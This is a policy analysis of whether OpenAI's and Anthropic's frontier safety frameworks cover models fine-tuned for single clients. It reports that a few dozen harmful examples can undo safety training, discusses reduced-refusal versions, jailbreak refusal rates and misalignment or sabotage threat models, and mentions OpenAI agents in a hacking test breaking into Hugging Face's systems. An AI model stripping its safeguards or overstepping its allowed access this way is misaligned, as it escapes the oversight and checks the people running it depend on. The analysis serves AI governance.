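# Whether frontier safety frameworks cover AI models customized for particular clients

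## What client versions are and what safety frameworks do

A frontier safety framework is a published policy that explains how an AI developer will look for and limit severe risks from its most capable models, on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have such policies, under names like Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework.

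Developers also supply models to single clients. A bank may want a model trained on its paperwork, and a security agency may want one that will discuss weapons. Either may get a client version, which is a general model (the base model) with further training for one client or a closed group. A prominent example is Claude Gov, the line of models that Anthropic supplies to US national security agencies. The extra training changes the base model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how a model responds. This training usually happens after the developer has finished testing the base model, so a policy that works well for public models may still fail to cover the versions made from them.

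### How a client version is made

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects prompts with good answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights until its own answers resemble them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for software developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI also suggests training a smaller model on a larger model's best answers, which can bring the smaller model close to the larger one on a narrow task.

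Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader in place of worked answers. The model attempts a task, the grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*, a news report on the launch of this method for one of OpenAI's reasoning models, warns, citing research, that fine-tuned models may be more prone to false statements and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse.

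A client with a very large archive may want the model to absorb its contents, which takes more than a few hundred examples. The developer then continues training the model on the client's own material. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, an announcement from April 2024, puts the amount at millions of examples or billions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI built such a model for case law with Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and had already tried instructions, document search and ordinary fine-tuning. Training on this scale has the clearest potential to add knowledge that the base model lacked and that tests of the base model therefore could not have found.

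Training can also produce a reduced-refusal model, which declines fewer requests. Developers teach their general models to decline certain requests, but some clients have legitimate reasons to make them. A developer's own testers do too, since a refusal can hide what a model can do. Reduced-refusal models are easy to make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, and that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo that training. The client of a reduced-refusal model may therefore be able to use a dangerous ability that the base model already had.

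Many kinds of customization don't change a model's weights. A client can write standing instructions, connect the model to its own files so that relevant passages appear beside each question, or rent a private server, and still be using the model the developer tested. Access rules don't change the weights either. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two access tiers for approved security defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a model named gpt-5.6-cyber in the same entry. A tier like this involves a client version only if the company also trained a model further for the people in it. Customization that leaves the weights unchanged can still carry risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a user can get around limits on a model's knowledge by putting dangerous material into the prompt. But a test result applies to a particular set of weights, and when the weights change,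 somebody has to decide whether the result still holds.

### Who trains the model and who can test it

Sometimes the developer trains the model for the client. OpenAI's assisted fine-tuning of 2024 came close to this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses*, the company's technical teams worked with clients on training data, evaluation systems and settings that went beyond the ordinary service. When the developer does the training, it has the new weights before the client can use them and can repeat every test it ran on the base model. If it skips those tests, it does so because of cost, time or a judgment that nothing relevant has changed.

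A client can also train a model through the developer's service. The client chooses the data and starts the job, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 content categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many test examples. It also tells clients to run their own evaluations. OpenAI's checks test what a model is willing to write. None measures how much the model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network, which is the concern of the safety frameworks, although the illicit advice category comes close. One job can produce several models, because OpenAI saves usable copies from the last three passes through the data. A client can also fine-tune an already fine-tuned model again.

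OpenAI is closing this service on a timetable that runs to 6 January 2027. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Finished models will keep working until the company retires their base models. The guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, for supervised fine-tuning, so clients could not retrain OpenAI's newest models this way in any case.

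A company other than the model's developer may also run the fine-tuning service. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of them. In this case, Microsoft is in the best position to check the fine-tuned models, although OpenAI built and assessed the base models.

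In the remaining arrangement, the client holds the weights, either because the developer published them or licensed them for use on the client's own machines. The client then controls the training and testing, and the developer may never learn that the new version exists. The developer has to find out what it wants to know about fine-tuned versions before handing over the weights, for instance by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes in its own laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies that release weights may have different practices from those that offer a model only through their own servers.

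### What a framework commits a developer to

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that year. More companies took it up through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework for severe risks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six that had not, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how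 the documents change, still counted twelve developers in September 2026. California and the European Union have meanwhile given the frameworks legal force.

The policies differ in wording and strictness but follow roughly the same order. A developer first identifies a threat, which is a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone with little training make a known biological weapon. The threats METR found most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious enough to call for stronger protection. For biological weapons, that could be the point at which the model gives someone with a basic scientific education real help beyond what they could manage without it.

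The developer then assesses the model's capabilities, using tests and judgment to decide whether it has reached the threshold. Testers may ask the model biology questions, have it carry out parts of the work, or compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. A model that refuses or holds back will look weaker than it is, and in seven of the twelve policies, the developer says it intends to draw out the model's full ability.

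If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others limit what users can get from the model through trained refusals, filters on prompts and answers, monitoring, or vetting of users. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second assessment, in which the developer checks whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable before deciding on release. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight. The last step is publication, which for a public model commonly takes the form of a system card, a report on the model's testing and safeguards that appears with the release.

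These frameworks may not bind developers very firmly. Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five developers, including Meta and xAI, with fuller frameworks, but notes that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

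Vague wording in a safety framework causes more trouble for client versions than for new flagship models. There is little doubt that a framework applies to a new flagship model, so the argument is over how well the developer followed it. But a reader may have to work out from a word like "model" or "deployment" whether it applies to a client version at all. The wording also changes over time, so any statement about what a framework covers holds only for a particular version of it. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that developers failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes in their own accounts. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because a language model assisted with the coding and no second person coded the texts independently.

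### Four questions and a bank's model

Four questions help clarify what happens to a client version. Does the policy apply to it? Does anyone test it again after the extra training? Do the base model's safeguards stay in place? Does the public learn about any of this? The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a large bank asks a developer for a model to help its fraud investigators. The developer's public model reached the threshold for biological weapons before release, so the developer trained it to refuse requests in that area and added filters. The model also tends to decline detailed questions about money laundering, which are most of what the investigators want to ask. The developer fine-tunes the model on 40,000 closed case files until it answers those questions.

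Whether the policy applies depends on what the developer promised. If it promised to assess each new frontier model before public release, the bank's version is probably not covered, since it is a variation on an older model and is never released to the public. If the promise covers any change that could raise the risk, someone at the developer has to look at the case files and conclude that they do not raise it.

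The developer might well decide not to repeat the biology tests, which would be defensible because training on fraud files wouldn't teach the model virology. Testing whether the model still refuses the requests it should would be more useful and cheaper. The testing would also depend on how the model was customized. If the bank had trained it through a service like OpenAI's, an automatic check of its content would have followed. The bank's own staff would have done the testing if the bank held the weights, and they would have measured how well the model spots fraud, with little reason to test anything else.

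Refusals are trained into the model's weights, and the training has just taught the model to refuse less on one subject. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also refuses less on biology. The Frontier Model Forum's figure of a few dozen examples refers to deliberately harmful data, and case files are milder, though there are far more of them. Other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, are outside the weights. They continue if the bank sends its questions to the developer's servers, but may stop if the bank runs the model on its own machines or forbids outsiders to read its investigators' queries.

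The public can read the base model's system card, which describes the model before the bank's training. The developer may publish nothing about the bank's version, and the bank may prefer that, since an account of what its investigators ask would help criminals. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the developer tested the bank's version and found it unchanged or never tested it.

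## OpenAI's policy: a changed model is covered if it may cross a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new models, and it also covers altered models if the alteration could create a severe risk that OpenAI has not already dealt with. A version customized for a client can therefore be covered, but OpenAI judges privately whether a particular one is.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force, although a replacement is overdue. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two capability levels, but a model named Astra reached that level in the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*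 (2026), a statement dated 18 August, OpenAI committed to "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models in version 2's three risk areas and at its two levels. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, written with legal duties in mind, but it continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

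### The scope clause

Under Section 3.2, OpenAI applies the framework to a "new or updated deployment" if there is a "plausible chance" that the model will reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. Each part of this rule affects whether the framework covers a client's version of a model.

OpenAI uses "deployment" to cover some systems that only its own staff use, as well as public releases. Supplying a model to a single client would ordinarily count as deployment.

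OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat, while a Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

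Someone has to judge whether a changed model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold before running the tests that would show whether it does. OpenAI gives no figure for that chance, which is the kind of vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticized.

A Safeguards Report is an internal document about a given deployment. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. If an existing report addresses the risks of a new deployment, the clause doesn't apply, even when the model is plainly above the threshold.

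OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the clause covers. One is every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 and o3. OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model", so a client version could count as a new frontier model or only as a variation on an existing one. Another example is an agentic system, which carries out tasks by itself, if it substantially extends what AI can do. Most client versions would not fit this example because they adapt an existing model to narrower work.

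The policy's closest example to a client version is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change makes the earlier reports on that model "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features as such changes. Enabling fine-tuning means letting clients train the model, so the example, read literally, requires OpenAI to assess that decision once, however many models clients then make. The list doesn't include a version that OpenAI itself trains for one client, but it is only illustrative, and removing a model's refusals for a client looks like a similar change.

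The remaining example is an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This example is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can tell that an increase is unexpected until they measure it. It also seems to leave out the gains a client paid for. If a security agency orders a model trained to find software flaws, an improvement in that skill is expected. The general clause should still cover that model, but only if someone at OpenAI recognizes that it might reach a threshold.

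When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This group of OpenAI leaders reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board of directors can reverse those decisions. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of test results and recommendations. But OpenAI does not promise to publish decisions about which models the framework covers, so an outsider would have no way of learning that the group had considered a client version and placed it outside the framework.

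If the clause covers a client version, OpenAI runs automated tests on it before deployment and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

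### Footnote 6 and base models already rated High

OpenAI's footnote 6, attached to the example about incremental updates, addresses models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less precise numbers to make them cheaper to run). If the base model did not cross a High threshold, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

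The rule makes sense for weak base models. A little training on office paperwork won't make a model far below the High threshold capable of helping someone build weapons, and testing every such model would take effort away from riskier ones. In April 2025, the rule suited all of OpenAI's models. The company wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The rule probably still suits the GPT-4.1 models that clients fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

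This test doesn't suit OpenAI's current flagships, because the company already treats them as having crossed a threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the company's first Critical rating on 1 September, after Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model's launch as GPT-6 Astra repeats the rating.

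GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. OpenAI's ratings, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry for both models. Sol is below High in AI self-improvement, but Astra is the first model rated High in that area that OpenAI has deployed externally.

Footnote 6 gives no rule for client versions of these models, so the general clause probably applies to them. A client version of GPT-6.2 Astra would then fall under the framework if it might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI exempts only the descendants of weaker models from additional safety measures, but this doesn't imply that all other models require them.

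The policy is harder to apply when the base model has crossed some thresholds but not others. Suppose OpenAI fine-tuned Sol on a client's AI research. Sol has crossed thresholds in two areas but not in self-improvement, the area where this training could matter. The footnote refers to a base model that did not cross "a High capability threshold", which could mean any threshold or only the relevant one. If OpenAI applies the footnote to each area separately, it could treat the new model as exempt for self-improvement unless it had reason to expect a significant gain.

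A model already rated High can also rise to Critical. Suppose a drug company has GPT-6.2 Astra trained on its laboratory records. Astra is already High in biology, so OpenAI should have a Safeguards Report on the risk of it helping novices make known biological threats. That report might not address the risk of it helping an expert design a new pathogen. The clause would cover the drug company's version if the training gave it a plausible chance of providing such help. This is a realistic possibility. Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, saw small net progress by the GPT-6.2 models on the tests for Critical biology. He doubted that they deserved the rating but was "not so confident that they don't".

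### Whether the base model's Safeguards Report carries over

OpenAI could reply that it has already dealt with the risks of its High and Critical models, and that the base model's Safeguards Report also covers a client version. The framework partly supports this, since OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments and thinks that most deployments may need few new ones. A new report would add little if the client uses its version through OpenAI's servers, with the same filters and monitoring, and the version still refuses what the base model refused.

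The reply is much weaker for a version that refuses less. The base model's Capabilities Report may well still hold, because OpenAI aims to run its capability tests on a variant with almost no safety refusals, and a client version that merely refuses less often shouldn't exceed that variant's results. The Safeguards Report is less likely to hold, since trained refusals may be among the safeguards it relies on.

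OpenAI relies partly on trained refusals to protect against cyber misuse, alongside classifiers that screen for abuse and later detection of misuse. For Astra, it did further work on the refusals, and the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI then fine-tuned Astra to accept such requests from one client, the 91.5% figure would no longer apply to that client's model. OpenAI lets a Safeguards Report cover a changed deployment if the report is still reasonably applicable, and a report that depended on this result would not be. The classifiers might also need checking, because some of them read the model's internal activity and further training could alter the patterns they look for.

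An outside test from autumn 2026 provides some evidence for both sides. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra under several safeguard settings. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, while earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

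This suggests that filters can make up for weak refusals, at least on one benchmark, so a client version that refuses less but keeps its filters might be safe enough. It also suggests that OpenAI can't assume refusals will carry over from one model to the next. SecureBio found the weakness by testing with the filters off. A client version that ran without OpenAI's filters would have the same weakness in actual use, and OpenAI would have to rewrite the base model's report based on whatever protection was left.

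Some of OpenAI's recent practices go beyond version 2 and could help. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning with tools to train a model at least as capable as Sol. It has also required its strictest security for work on Astra. These rules would apply while OpenAI was making a client version of Astra, whatever footnote 6 implies. But they are meant to catch a model that misbehaves or breaks out during training, and they wouldn't measure how much the finished version could help its users do harm.

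OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, employee use and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI has acted on this policy by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. If OpenAI treats a client version as a new model, these reviews would address most of the concern about inherited reports. But the stages follow one model from training to release, and a client version starts from a model that has already passed them all. EconoTimes describes no separate review for a model that OpenAI retrains after release.

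### Trust-based access as a safeguard

A client version with weak refusals can still satisfy the framework, because OpenAI accepts users' trustworthiness as a safeguard. OpenAI allows three arguments that a model is safe from malicious users. The first is robustness, which means users can't get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second is usage monitoring, which means OpenAI catches abusers before they do unacceptable harm. The third is trust-based access, which means the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI requires that one or more of these arguments cover every plausible known route to harm, so trust could in principle be enough by itself.

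Measures that could support such an argument include an established relationship with the customer, identity checks, and usage policies that reserve stronger capabilities for trusted users. OpenAI can also vary the terms of access, such as who may fine-tune a model or receive its weights. Fine-tuning is therefore both a change that may call for a new assessment under the framework and a privilege for clients OpenAI trusts.

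OpenAI already restricts access in this way. When it announced Astra's Critical rating, it planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its ordinary safeguards might block legitimate work, which is one reason a professional client would want a version with fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, also has a separate heading for trust-based access.

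There is a good case for this safeguard, because a defence laboratory that studies pathogens legitimately needs answers that OpenAI shouldn't give the public. But even if the client is trustworthy, an employee could misuse the model or an intruder could steal an account. OpenAI suggests checking trust-based access by gradually widening the group of users and watching for abuse. This is little help when there is only one client, which may not allow monitoring.

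Trusting the client also doesn't address the risk that the model causes harm without anyone asking it to. Vetting a security agency's staff, for example, doesn't affect whether the agency's model will stay within its instructions. OpenAI covers this risk separately, under safeguards against a misaligned model. It requires a safeguards report on misalignment once a model is High or Critical in any of the three areas.

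Trust-based access also undercuts the claim that the old Safeguards Report covers the client version. The public model may be acceptable because it refuses certain requests, but if the client version is acceptable because its users are trustworthy, OpenAI needs evidence about the client, which a report written for the public model would not contain. OpenAI may have that evidence and may reach the right decision, but under its own framework it should still make the argument in a report on the client's deployment.

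### What OpenAI promises to publish

The scope clause covers any deployment that might cross an unaddressed threshold, but OpenAI commits to publishing results only for "major deployments". For those, it will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each of the three areas and its reasons for deploying. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

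The framework doesn't define a "major" deployment. If "major" refers to the number of users, a release to a single client would rarely qualify. If it refers to the possible consequences, there would be a strong case for including a Critical cyber model with reduced refusals released to an intelligence agency. "Major" probably refers to the number of users, because OpenAI's stated purpose is to help the public understand the state of frontier AI capabilities, and it can do that by reporting on the base model. On that reading, OpenAI could test a client version thoroughly, write a full Safeguards Report and publish nothing without breaking its promise.

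In practice, OpenAI publishes a good deal about modest changes to the models it announces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety card for an October update to two existing models, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra. When it built always-on agents called dots on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about them to that model's card. This record makes it more likely that OpenAI would document a specialized model it launched openly. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a version made for one client, which it might never announce.

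## Anthropic's policy: public models, internal models and what lies between

Whether Anthropic's framework covers a changed model depends largely on who uses it, while OpenAI bases the decision on what the model might now be able to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a risk assessment of every model it has "publicly deployed" and of some that only its own staff use. A version made for a single outside client is, in ordinary English, neither public nor internal, so Anthropic may have no duty to report on it, even if the extra training made it more dangerous.

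Anthropic's current policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July and still listed as the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The version 3 series began in February with a complete rewrite, which Williams and Freund analyze in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI. They explain that Anthropic had previously set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability and implied that it would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. It now recommends many of the stronger safeguards to the whole industry without committing to adopt them on its own. In exchange, it offers more openness, mainly through Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them.

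Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause. They later came to see it more favourably, partly because of the Risk Reports. But for models that the reports leave out, nothing has replaced the commitment to pause.

### Which models the Risk Reports cover

In Section 3.1, Anthropic promises that a Risk Report will cover the risks of its "models and actions" as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Supplying a model to an intelligence agency is an action, so it fits this broad wording. But the section then requires the report to include only publicly deployed models and any internally deployed models that meet a test.

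An internal model meets the test if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report in either of two areas. The first is high-stakes misalignment, where a model with wide access to sensitive systems commits sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The second is automated research and development, where models speed up scientific work, above all AI research, so much that new dangers arise very quickly. An internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously always meets the test.

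For every model in scope, Anthropic must report its capability and alignment evaluations, describe its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It publishes a report every three to six months.

The rule has led Anthropic to report on models that outsiders would otherwise have known nothing about. The August 2026 report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guessed was probably the best model in the world. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company uses it heavily for coding and other internal work, and also trains many exploratory models that it never intends to release. Williams and Freund praised the coverage of internal models and knew of no other frontier developer that explained such decisions in a structured way. Like Anthropic, they described the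 scope as public models plus some internal ones. They did not discuss versions supplied to clients.

Anthropic doesn't define "publicly deployed" in the scope section. The phrase could mean that the general public can use the model, which would exclude Claude Gov and any version built for a single bank. It could also mean that someone outside Anthropic can use the model, which would include those versions. California's law on frontier models is closer to the broader meaning, since it counts making a model available to a third party as deployment. But Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

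"Internally deployed" doesn't clearly cover models customized for clients either, since an agency that runs Claude for its analysts isn't using it inside Anthropic. Anthropic could treat every non-public model as internal, but that would be a generous reading of the word.

Anthropic's policy used to have a category for such clients. Version 2.0, from October 2024, distinguished general-access systems from internal use, safety testing and "deployments to sufficiently trusted users". General-access systems with dangerous capabilities had to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards. A model customized for a security agency would easily have fitted the trusted-user category, for which Anthropic required access controls and monitoring.

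The gap may soon matter more. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If it supplies new models to selected clients during the pause, more of its strongest models will be in use outside the company without having been released to the general public.

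### A client version that is stronger in biology

Suppose a defence laboratory asks for a version of Claude trained on its records of pathogen work, and the training makes the model significantly better at planning such work. What Anthropic has to publish depends on how it classifies the model.

If "publicly deployed" includes any outside use, the laboratory's version belongs in the next Risk Report, along with its test results. The August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August. The policy allows six months between reports, so a model supplied on 16 July might not appear in one until mid-February, almost seven months later.

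Anthropic also promises off-cycle updates, which are separate analyses of individual models that can't wait for the next report. It must publish one when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. It isn't clear whether being more capable in one field is enough to require an update. The laboratory's version might be Anthropic's best model for virology but ordinary at everything else, particularly if the company made it from an older base model.

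If "publicly deployed" means open to the general public, neither duty applies. Treating the laboratory's version as internal wouldn't change that. Anthropic must publish an off-cycle analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. But this requirement covers only misalignment and automated research, so a large gain in the model's biology capabilities would not trigger it.

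One reasonable explanation for leaving biology out of the rule for internal models is that a company's researchers are unlikely to use its models to make a weapon, whereas a model that helps to train its successors could do harm from inside the company. This reasoning doesn't extend to an outside client, whose staff Anthropic neither hires nor supervises. Biological risk outside public products is also not purely hypothetical. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August report that biological weapons filters had not run on outside contractors' exchanges for eleven months. These contractors were working for Anthropic, so such gaps can occur even where the company controls the arrangement.

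A client version with a greater risk of misalignment is more likely to be covered, because both lists include that risk. Anthropic expects the danger to come first from models used heavily within AI companies, but adds that it may later apply to "AI systems deployed within government", which fairly describes Claude Gov's setting. But Anthropic has not added government use to the tests in section 3.1, so it would still have to treat the agency's version as either public or internal before it had any duty to report.

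Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyber abilities. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's rewrite removed references to cyber operations, which had previously only been under "active assessment", along with radiological and nuclear risks. They suggested that Anthropic may no longer expect these to cause catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz understood the argument but found the omission odd. This is an important difference from OpenAI for client versions, because OpenAI would have to consider whether a model trained to hack for a security agency had crossed a threshold, while Anthropic would have to consider it only as far as its hacking skill made one of the policy's listed threats worse.

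### The earlier rule on reassessment

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule for assessing models based on how much they had changed. Version 2.0 of its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective Compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better training methods. Post-training enhancements include fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the rule.

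In each assessment, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, including the one for help with biological weapons. As the changelog describes it, the rule applied whether or not the public could use the model.

Most client versions would not have triggered a new assessment by themselves. Fine-tuning a model on a client's documents takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the base model, so it would almost never produce a fourfold increase. A version made a few weeks after Anthropic tested the base model wouldn't have reached the six-month limit either, though one built much later, after many rounds of improvement, would have. The rule also missed a change that matters a great deal for clients, because fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can weaken a model's refusals without adding noticeably to the computing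 power or time that the rule measured.

With a fixed interval between evaluations, people could tell when Anthropic had missed a deadline. The original limit was three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged frequent testing at the expense of thoroughness. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a new analysis depends on whether Anthropic "determines" that a model is "significantly" more capable or risky, and outsiders cannot tell whether that determination is late.

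For public models, the change may make little difference, because Anthropic now has to reassess them in a Risk Report at least every six months. Coverage is weaker for client versions that aren't public, because Anthropic replaced a rule that could eventually have covered them, however crudely, with a schedule that may not include them.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, critics accused Anthropic of misapplying the term "publicly deployed" to its release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave a few outside customers access through a limited research programme. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, in which partners including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase would use the model to secure important software. Many of these partners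 had already been using it for several weeks. More than 40 other organizations received access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was in force when the early access began. It required Anthropic, when publicly deploying a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic published that discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April.

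The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argued that the discussion was weeks late. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own system card, which cited the policy's duty to publish a discussion when releasing a significantly more capable model, then stated that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. This implied that Anthropic regarded the April release as public deployment, although the general public still had no access to the model. If access for 40 selected organizations counted as public, the author saw no principled reason to treat the launch partners' earlier access differently, since those partners run much of the internet and a misaligned model could have done at least as much damage in their hands.

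A commenter on the post offered the best contrary reading. The commenter thought that public deployment naturally means access for members of the general public. On this view, Anthropic had not publicly deployed the model even on 7 April, and its discussion was early rather than late. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have copied the system card passage from an earlier card, or drafted it while planning a general release. Other accounts fit this reading. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic explicitly decided not to make the model publicly available. In late May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) still contrasted Anthropic's limited release of Mythos with its plan to offer comparable models to all customers.

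Others in the thread were unconvinced. One complained that Anthropic tends to imply a broad commitment and then retreat to a narrower one when people hold it to the first. Another accepted that the narrow reading was reasonable but pointed out that, under it, the policy did not address a model available to only a few outside parties. Anthropic does not appear to have replied in the thread.

The narrow reading is probably closer to ordinary usage, and a single passage in a system card is weak evidence of how Anthropic interprets the policy. But the narrow reading also reduces the policy's coverage the most. If a dozen of the world's largest technology and finance companies can use a model for weeks without it counting as publicly deployed, a version for one agency can stay outside the rule indefinitely. The broad reading would cover every client version, including thousands of harmless ones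 if clients trained their own, though Anthropic could handle those in groups.

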